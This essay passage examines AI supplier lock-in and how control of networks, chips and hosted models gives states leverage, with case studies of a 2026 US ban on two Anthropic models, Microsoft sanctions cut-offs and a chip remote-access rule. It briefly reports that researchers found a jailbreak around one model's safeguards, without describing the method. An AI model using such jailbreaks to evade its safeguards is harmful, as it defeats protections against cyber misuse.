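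Lock-in lets a supplier raise its prices without losing customers, but only up to a point. If the present provider charged another €200,000 a year for each system, the saving from leaving would double and the time to break even on moving twenty systems would fall to 2.9 years. Under the threat of a cutoff, the agency would instead care about how soon it could leave, whatever the cost. If its engineers can move one system a month, moving all twenty will take 20 months.

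### Exporting the whole stack

The licensing agency became dependent one purchase at a time, but under the American AI Exports Program a foreign government could buy every layer together. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme and required it to invite proposals from groups of companies. Each proposal must offer a "full-stack" package, with data preparation and security as well as the layers from chips to applications. The companies must also name their target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. Packages the department selects get priority access to federal support, including loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance.

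A package of systems that already work together appeals to a buyer with few engineers of its own, but it also means the systems are connected from the first day. In the worked example, a ministry that bought ten systems at once would immediately face a break-even of 3.8 years, which the licensing agency might take a decade to reach. Cheap federal finance makes it less expensive to join but not to leave. A government that borrowed to build a data centre would still owe the money after changing supplier.

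How hard a package is to leave will depend on the contract, and above all on who owns the data centre. If the ministry owns it, it can keep the building and the chips and replace the American model with an open-weight one. If an American company owns the data centre and rents out the service, the ministry keeps only its data when it leaves. The order allows either arrangement. It also shows only what the US government wants to sell, and no country becomes dependent until its government signs a contract and moves its work onto the system.

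### Whether AI models are easier to replace

Customers of AI models may seem to avoid most of these difficulties. Many AI developers' models accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer can sometimes change supplier by editing a web address, an access key and the name of the model. There is no database to move, and the new model can answer the next request.

Customers can usually change AI models easily when the task is self-contained. If a licensing agency uses a model to translate letters or sort applications by type, it can send a few hundred old cases to a rival model, compare the answers and switch within days. It can also keep two suppliers running and send each request to the cheaper one. Consistent with this, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that selling access to models was still a small part of the big cloud companies' business and did little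 to draw customers to their other services.

However, two models that accept requests in the same format can rank the same patient differently. A programmer can change the model behind a hospital's triage software in a minute, but the hospital then has to test the software again, which can take months, and may need a regulator's approval. Instructions that staff have refined for one model may also work less well with another.

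Agents are harder to replace than models because they have permissions and a working history. Amazon and Microsoft have begun to support shared standards for connecting agents to their cloud services, which should make new connections easier to build. The EU's Data Act may help customers keep the history, since Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today* (2025) reports that they must be able to retain insights from analytics and AI when they switch providers. A new agent would still have to use those insights to produce work of the same quality.

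Often the customer never chose the AI model separately. Microsoft builds its AI assistant, Copilot, into the office software that most British organisations already use. In a submission to the CMA, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained that some Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat free of charge. The provider has an interest in the outcome, but the regulator takes the concern seriously enough to examine whether customers can freely choose other AI tools. Stanciuc reports Microsoft's reply that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with other companies' products.

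A customer that can switch models may still be choosing among American ones. Replacing Anthropic's model with OpenAI's would protect the licensing agency against a price rise or a bankruptcy, but not against an American export control that covers both. To avoid such a control, the agency would need a Chinese or open-weight model and chips to run it on. That model would probably be some months behind the best. One agency could find the chips easily enough, but if a whole country lost American models in the same week, its hospitals, banks and ministries would all be looking for chips at once.

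## How control of a network becomes power over other states

A company whose customers cannot easily leave can charge them more. Its government gains power over other countries only if many foreign customers depend on the same few suppliers and the government can tell those suppliers what to do. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how the United States gained this position in banking and on the internet, and much of the later writing on AI and state power borrows its terms.

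### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them, such as channels for sending payment instructions. A hundred banks would need 4,950 ties to deal with one another directly, but only 100 if they all went through one intermediary. A new bank therefore tends to connect where most others already have, and a few nodes, called hubs, end up with most of the ties. A rival may offer a better service than the hub, but nobody wants to switch until enough others have.

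Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who pioneered the study of interdependence, expected such inequalities to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman argue that important networks have instead become more centralised, mainly because businesses wanted efficiency, not because any government planned it. They make an exception for markets such as oil, where supply is too varied for anyone to control it from a single point.

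AI fits this account only in part. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them, not a network. A bank that leaves the common messaging system loses contact with other banks, so it cannot sensibly leave alone. A hospital that drops an American model can still exchange records with hospitals that keep it. Countries can therefore leave an AI supplier one at a time, although the supplier's scale and the cost of moving may deter them.

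### SWIFT and the dollar

Until the 1970s, banks sent payment instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. The First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, built a replacement and hoped to profit as other banks adopted it. European banks and some of the bank's American competitors feared depending on its system, so they founded a cooperative, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year.

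SWIFT's messages show who is paying whom. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could hardly resist, partly because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist money. European politicians protested when this became public, but EU governments accepted it as long as Washington shared what it found. This is Farrell and Newman's main evidence for the panopticon effect in finance.

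Their evidence for the chokepoint effect comes from Iran. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU banned SWIFT from serving those banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the ban a priority in the talks over its nuclear programme, and the 2015 agreement lifted it. Other sanctions were hurting Iran at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of Iran's concession was due to the SWIFT ban.

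Farrell and Newman think Washington might have struggled to act alone in 2012 if Europe had firmly opposed it. When the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU objected, but SWIFT, although based in Belgium, still removed major Iranian institutions from its network under the threat of American sanctions.

Dollar clearing, the settlement of payments in dollars, helps explain how control of a network becomes power over other states. When a Turkish importer pays a Korean exporter in dollars, their banks usually settle through accounts at banks in the United States, which must obey American law. A foreign bank that loses access to those accounts can barely do business in dollars, which are involved in nearly 90 per cent of currency trades (Fishman, *How to Fight an Economic War*, 2026). American sanctions can therefore frighten companies with no office in America.

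Russia shows that such pressure may achieve little when the target cares more about something else. Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014, but it kept Crimea. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 despite Washington's warnings of severe consequences. The G7 countries then froze its central bank's reserves. Economic measures may have weakened Russia, but the war continued.

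### Legal authority and the institutions to use it

According to Farrell and Newman, a state can exploit a hub only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and institutions that can turn this authority into orders. The EU had authority over SWIFT but only partly met the institutional condition. It has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it acted against Iran only after its members agreed to do so at US urging.

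"Weaponized Interdependence" uses the internet as an example of a network that the United States could monitor but not cut other states off from. Much of the world's traffic passed through American companies, and under the PRISM programme the government could compel them to hand over records on foreigners. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency. But the government had no agency that could order these companies to cut other states off. It had also promised to keep online business largely free of government control, and it thought an open internet served American interests.

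The legal means to cut off access to AI have grown since then. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022. In January 2025 it extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, but the underlying export law remained. In June 2026 the government used that law to order Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models.

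The law is not settled. Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority for that order plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the government can treat access to a model on a company's own servers as an export, since the user receives only the model's answers. If a court accepted this objection, hosted models would be harder to withdraw, but the controls on chips would remain.

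### What a cloud or model provider can see

A model provider knows little about who its users are. R Street, an American think tank, notes that a new user gives an email address and fills in a form that does not ask for nationality. The provider also sees an internet address, but the user can easily disguise their location.

A company that hosts an AI model can see far more of what its customers write than one that stores their encrypted files or processes their payments. A bank that stores encrypted files in a foreign cloud and keeps the key reveals little to the host. But a model usually needs readable text to produce an answer, so a bank that asks a hosted model to assess a loan has to send it the details. A payment message shows that one company paid another, while a request to a model may also reveal why, and what the company plans to do next. An AI agent with access to staff email can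 expose even more. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer sees none of this.

The US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) lets law enforcement agencies compel US technology companies to hand over data on their servers, wherever the servers are. If a foreign ministry stores its files in an American company's data centre in Frankfurt, American agencies could still obtain them. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) write in *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* that the Act conflicts directly with the EU's data protection law, so a provider may be unable to obey both. They add that China's laws give its government broad access to data stored in China.

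The CLOUD Act concerns law enforcement, while programmes such as PRISM operate under separate intelligence powers. Neither means officials read everything. Farrell and Newman's evidence for the panopticon effect comes from payment records and internet traffic, so applying the effect to AI is an inference from what providers can see and what the law allows.

### What a government can withhold

Chips are unusually easy to control. Akimitsu cites 2024 research that gives four reasons: governments can detect computing hardware, count it and keep it from particular buyers, and very few companies make it. Open-weight models have almost the opposite qualities, since no government can recall every copy.

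A provider can easily switch off a hosted model for everyone, but it is hard to cut off only certain users. SWIFT could disconnect only Iranian banks because it could identify each bank. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it disabled the two models for everybody. A provider could probably identify a foreign ministry, whose name is on a contract, more reliably than the people behind millions of individual accounts. The less precise a cut-off is, the more it hurts citizens and companies in the country imposing it, and the less often that country's government will want to use it.

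Fishman proposes three tests of a true chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must have a dominant share of the market, typically close to 90 per cent. The target must have no substitute in the short term. Using the chokepoint must also hurt the target much more than the state that controls it. Advanced AI chips come close to passing all three, since Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the market above 85 per cent. Cloud services are a less certain case because the big American providers hold less than 90 per cent of the market. Other suppliers exist, but probably not enough for a whole country that has to switch quickly.

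American AI models are not yet a chokepoint, because Chinese open-weight models can do much of the same work. Only tasks that need the very best model lack a substitute, so the strength of this chokepoint would depend on how much more useful the best models are than the alternatives. Fishman thinks American models could become another chokepoint if the United States keeps its lead and businesses around the world come to rely on them.

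### Access with conditions

A government that controls a scarce product can sell it on conditions instead of refusing to sell. The January 2025 rule would have imposed such conditions on most of the world. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips, shut out countries under arms embargoes almost completely, and capped everyone else's imports. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were among the restricted countries.

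After dropping the rule, the Trump administration made deals with individual countries. According to Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025), the United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt American technology security standards and offered to finance infrastructure and supply cheap energy in return for leading Nvidia chips. The deal includes a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi, which American cloud companies and the Emirati firm G42 are to operate.

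These terms are good evidence that control over chips can change another state's policy, and Washington did not need to cut off a working service to do it. They also show the limits of that control, since the Emirates had money and electricity that American companies wanted and received some of the world's most sought-after chips in return. The American position could strengthen later, because chips become outdated and the Emirates will need new licences to replace them.

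Selling technology to a country and denying it technology also serve different purposes. Fishman describes a split in the Trump administration between officials who wanted tighter controls to slow China's progress in AI and others, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted China "addicted" to American chips. A country that has never had American chips loses nothing new if Washington withholds them. The single-superpower scenario therefore requires the United States to sell its technology widely, although every sale to a rival also makes that rival more capable.

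### Defaults and standards

Control over defaults and standards may give a state a third kind of influence, beyond the two effects Farrell and Newman describe. Weymouth's clearest example is CUDA, the software programmers use to work with Nvidia's chips. It has become standard for AI development, so a company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite its programs. CUDA has network effects because programmers learn the tools that other programmers use.

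China exports standards by selling systems in bundles. Its Digital Silk Road programme combines cloud services, cables, surveillance and software for government offices. In Islamabad, for example, Huawei's Safe City project built facial recognition and live tracking of suspects into the local security system. Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. Most probably sell ordinary storage and processing, because Chinese companies play only a small part in AI computing abroad.

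There is good evidence that standards spread in these ways, but much less that they give a government power over other states. CUDA mostly benefits Nvidia, and Weymouth does not show that it has won the US government any concessions. Cities that buy Chinese surveillance systems may have wanted to watch their residents anyway. The EU provides some of the strongest evidence of a government spreading its rules abroad, and its influence comes from being a large customer. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers AI systems to users in the EU, wherever the company is based. A large market can therefore set rules for technology it does not make, which counts against the idea that the leading producer will write the rules for everyone.

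### When a threat works

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) stresses that weaponized interdependence gives a state a bargaining advantage. A simple way to estimate that advantage is to calculate the target's expected loss, which is the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the loss per day and the number of days needed to replace the service. The target gives in if it would lose less by meeting the demand.

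Suppose a country sees a 30% chance of losing its foreign cloud and AI services. Each day without them would cost it $50 million, and replacing them would take 100 days, so its expected loss is $1.5 billion. If it could replace them in 20 days, the expected loss would fall to $300 million. Washington then demands that the country end a tax on American technology companies, and ending it would cost the country $800 million. The country gives in if replacement would take 100 days, but refuses if it would take only 20. As long as the threat remains, the country could also justify spending up to $1.2 billion on preparations that cut the replacement time from 100 days to 20.

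The rule leaves out market share because a large share matters only if it makes replacement slow. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shortages followed when China curbed exports. But American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak, so China's leverage did not last. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists what slows replacement in AI: switching costs, the time it takes to approve a new supplier, low stocks and the time it takes to build new capacity. A second chip designer, for instance, does little to help if both designers use the same foundry.

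The $1.5 billion is probably too high for two reasons. First, the country would not lose $50 million on every one of the 100 days, because its government would restore the most important services first. If the daily loss fell steadily to zero, the expected loss would halve to $750 million. Second, giving in may not remove the danger. If there were still a 0.1 chance of a cut-off afterwards, giving in would be worth $1 billion with a constant daily loss, or $500 million with a falling one. In that last case, the country should refuse to drop its tax.

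The chance of a cut-off depends partly on how much it would hurt the state making the threat. President Trump exempted most Canadian imports from tariffs soon after taking office, even though Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States, which seems to give Washington enormous power over it. By one estimate, a 25 per cent tariff on Canadian goods would cost Americans about $700 per household. If Washington cut an ally off from cloud services, American companies would likewise lose a customer, and the move might frighten others away.

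The rule suggests that control of AI infrastructure is more useful for winning disputes over taxes, purchasing or regulation than for making a state surrender territory. It leaves out pride, public anger and a leader's fear of looking weak, which would make a government more likely to refuse. The rule also explains why the controlling state may try to keep its customers from finding other suppliers. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) argues that those who control a hub do this because their leverage over a target lasts only while the target depends on them.

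### Whether the power belongs to states or companies

Companies hold some of this power too, because they own the data centres and the models. Weymouth calls the leading AI firms "digital warlords", independent powers that states may restrain or win over but cannot fully control. OpenAI, for instance, decides who may use its most advanced systems and on what terms. The firms bargain directly with states, offering access in return for cheap energy or investment. Weymouth argues that existing trade rules do little to restrain these firms because governments wrote the rules to discipline other governments.

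Past cut-offs suggest that companies have limited independence from governments. For most of the 1990s, SWIFT refused to share its records, but it gave in once the US Treasury had a legal order and a strong political reason. Anthropic disabled its models on the day it received the government's letter. When a government is willing to enforce its law, a company with offices, staff and bank accounts in that country has little choice but to comply.

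A government can stop a sale more easily than it can make a company invent a model, build a data centre in Kenya or sell at a loss. Companies largely decide where to invest, what to charge and which requests their models refuse. They may also refuse their own government, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon would not accept limits on military use. The state therefore holds most of the power to deny service, while companies mostly set the defaults. The Chinese state has more control over both because Beijing requires technology companies to follow national priorities.

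Weymouth expects governments and companies to form "techno-blocs", alliances that coordinate control over AI and exclude outsiders. The bargain with the Emirates is one example. Germany is trying a more independent arrangement, in which its public services would use OpenAI's technology in a cloud run by the German company SAP. That would protect Germany's data better than an American cloud would, but it probably wouldn't make its access to new OpenAI models any more secure.

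Promises of access to a service are less believable when both a company and a government can cut it off. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI companies have legal duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. If an American president promised an ally uninterrupted access, the company might still withdraw an unprofitable product, and a later president might overrule a similar promise made by the company.

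### Chokepoints in other hands

In 2019, Farrell and Newman expected states to respond to such pressure by leaving the networks or building their own. After Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing pushed harder to make its own chips. Western sanctions on Russia in 2014 also encouraged China to launch a payment system for its own currency in 2015. According to Fishman, that system now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is much smaller than SWIFT, but China wants it as insurance and does not need it to replace the dollar.

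So far, users have been slow to abandon the dollar. In the three years after the G7 froze Russia's reserves, the dollar's share of international payments rose, while the shares of the euro, the pound and the yen fell. Fishman attributes this to the allies acting together, which left none of their currencies looking safer than the dollar. A state can therefore use a chokepoint without driving customers away, as long as the owners of the obvious alternatives join in. That is difficult in AI, because China owns the most obvious alternative to American models.

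Farrell and Newman revised their view in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Weaponized World Economy". Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell's commentary on the essay, summarises their new view that the United States is no longer the only power with economic and technological chokepoints. China had just used its control of rare earths to make Washington moderate its threats. Farrell and Newman also argue that the Trump administration is weakening the institutions that made American pressure effective, and that other countries may come to prefer rival technology, especially if China leads in energy.

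Fishman accepts that both sides can now hurt each other but thinks the American chokepoints are stronger. The dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are harder to replace than processed rare earths, which other countries could produce if they accepted the cost and pollution. Fishman thinks the main American weakness is a low tolerance for economic pain. China's counter-threats can work even if they are weaker than American ones, as long as they threaten more harm than a particular American demand is worth to Washington.

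Farrell also describes the bet behind President Biden's chip controls. Some officials believed that self-improving AI might be close, and that reaching it first would give the United States so large an advantage that losing some leverage over China would hardly matter. Farrell doubted that such AI was near. Progress since then has made that doubt harder to sustain. But a lead in AI would free the United States from Chinese pressure only if it also helped Americans replace what they buy from China, and new mines and refineries take years to build.

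## Services that have been cut off: the June 2026 model ban and earlier cases

The US government has barred foreigners from leading AI models once, in June 2026, and it lifted the ban after 18 days. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called it the first export control to target specific AI models. In 2025, sanctions led to two smaller cut-offs from Microsoft's email and office software.

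### Foreign access before the ban

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, they used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, lists Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First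 EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but anyone could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards that block many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough that the model could be used as a cyber weapon.

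At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

The order applied by nationality, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It covered a Canadian on a student visa in Boston but not an American on holiday in Toronto. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), selective enforcement was also impractical because customers share the same cloud service. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

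Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known weaknesses. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstrated attack.

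If that is right, the ban denied China little that it did not already have. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. But the government's letter gave no details of the threat, so outsiders have had little to compare with the company's account.

The government's motive is also disputed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* questions why Commerce singled out one company, and notes that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* gives a more innocent explanation, that officials were worried about safety and the only legal tool available was export control, which applies to foreigners. In either case, allied countries were not the target.

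### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that could reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground can hardly justify an order that also bars a British hospital or a Japanese bank, because it covers only a short list of countries.

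A larger difficulty is that export law normally covers things a company hands over, such as a model's weights, while a Fable 5 user receives only answers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

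The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so it would be odd to treat an AI model's answers more strictly.

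On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably let it avoid a ruling. Another company that receives such a letter will face the same uncertainty and have only hours to decide whether to obey.

### Partial release and the return of service

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The partners were over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

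OpenAI limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day. After showing the model's capabilities to the government, the company released it first, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government issued no export control order. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June that set up government vetting of advanced models before release, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes that vetting as voluntary. But after what had happened to Anthropic, the government's request was hard to refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "optimal", and the company expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

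The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

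Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful than before.

When Fable 5 returned, American organisations had already been using Mythos 5 for days, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for foreign Glasswing partners. Those partners presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention. Woodward and Rogoyski see such selective restoration as a way to win concessions from foreign governments, like those the Emirates made in return for chips. In June 2026 Washington imposed conditions on Anthropic but, as far as is publicly known, not on any foreign government.

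### What customers lost, and their reactions

Some businesses had already built the models into their daily work, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that the models stopped in the middle of tasks. Customers who used the models through a large cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Google's, lost access at the same moment as everyone else because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

Most customers also had no claim under their contracts. Service agreements usually cover failures by the provider, such as a broken data centre, and companies plan for those. In this case Anthropic's equipment worked, but the law forbade the company to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the usual business continuity plans had not covered the risk of a shutdown that the provider cannot fix.

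The practical remedy was to send requests to a different model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that even after switching, they might need to do new testing or check their promises to their own customers. It also pointed to software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company with such software might have started using Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to, and found out only when the model stopped working.

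*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that someone else can unplug. At that week's G7 summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist" and warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched access off like a light (Newsday, 2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks on how allies might get the models through trusted partners, so Macron first responded to the ban by asking for access rather than proposing retaliation.

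Business customers were alarmed as well, though fewer of them planned to leave. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken an American cut-off seriously as a possibility until that weekend. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43 per cent of organisations said cost and performance mattered more to them than sovereignty. Warner thought most executives he spoke to still put cost and performance first. The ban pushed governments to look for other suppliers, but customers who have just got the best model back have little immediate reason to give it up.

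### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

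Many later accounts say that Microsoft cut off the court, but the company said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court as an institution, and its president, Brad Smith, repeated this in June. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected after a process in which it was in contact with the court, but did not make clear who had closed his account. The safest conclusion is that Khan lost his email because of American sanctions, while his colleagues kept theirs.

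So the effect on the court's work was probably small, and the sanctions did not make the court withdraw its warrant. But the case shows that American law can reach an individual official at an international body in the Netherlands, a US ally that supports the court.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, at Vadinar in Gujarat. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of the company, and the European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams.

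Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, saying Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from software it had fully paid for, although neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services on about 30 July and said it was discussing Nayara's case with the EU. The refinery kept running throughout. It processed less oil that summer, mainly because shipping companies were avoiding its fuel.

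The EU imposed the sanctions in this case, and the United States had imposed none on Nayara. The EU has no cloud company close to Microsoft's size, but Microsoft has European subsidiaries and a large European business, and it evidently decided that ignoring the sanctions was too risky. The EU's large market, which already lets it set rules for foreign AI companies, can therefore also cause a company in a third country to lose its service. In the single-superpower scenario, only the platform's home state has that power. The EU's influence does little to reassure India, which was exposed to the decisions of two foreign governments instead of one.

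### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

The cut-offs described so far ended services that people were using, but in November 2026 the United States restricted the chips that such services run on. Chinese AI companies cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

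This rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order because export law plainly covers physical products such as chips, and the government can attach conditions to where they go and whom they serve. The burden falls on the data centre's owner, who may be in a third country. An operator in Southeast Asia, for example, might have to choose between keeping its Chinese tenants and receiving its next delivery from Nvidia.

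Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, could be one of the companies most affected. *The Business Times* reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. This estimate comes from unnamed sources. The rule is only about two weeks old, so nobody can yet observe its effect on a finished model.

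If the estimate is roughly right, the rule also affects countries that have never rented an American chip. Many of them see Chinese open-weight models as a fallback in case of an American ban. The models Moonshot has already published will keep working, but their replacements would arrive later and the frontier premium would grow.

### Speed, precision and the cost at home

| | Khan's email | Nayara Energy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Remote chips |
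|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government responsible | United States | European Union | United States | United States |
| Who lost the service | One official | One company | Every user | Chinese companies without a licensed supplier |
| Time from decision to loss | Three months at most | Four days | Hours | Gradual |
| How it ended | He changed provider | Restored after about a week | Restored after 18 days | Still in force |

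Microsoft knew whom it was cutting off in the two sanctions cases, but the June ban affected everyone, so much of the harm fell on Americans. Cybersecurity teams in the United States lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers could still use other models. A researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the ban an "own goal", and CEPA likewise argues that it hurt network defenders and helped Chinese competitors. The order also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

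That cost helps explain why the ban ended so quickly. Three days into the ban, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides wanted a settlement, and that the government wanted one because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any proportionate measure between ignoring a security problem and shutting a model down. The November rule costs Nvidia and its customers some business, but no American loses a service, so there is much less domestic pressure to withdraw it.

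A future ban on models may be better targeted. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their staff are foreign nationals and which of their programs use frontier models. If enough companies do this, and providers learn to verify nationality, Washington could exclude foreigners while Americans continue to work normally, which would make a ban easier to impose and maintain.

### Why a short cut-off is weak evidence about a long one

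Fable 5 had been available for only three days when customers lost access. Few would have had time to retrain staff or dismantle an older system, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. Nobody lost access to all American models or to American cloud services. The ban therefore tested only the loss of one supplier's newest product, whereas the scenario concerns countries that lose everything their hospitals and banks run on.

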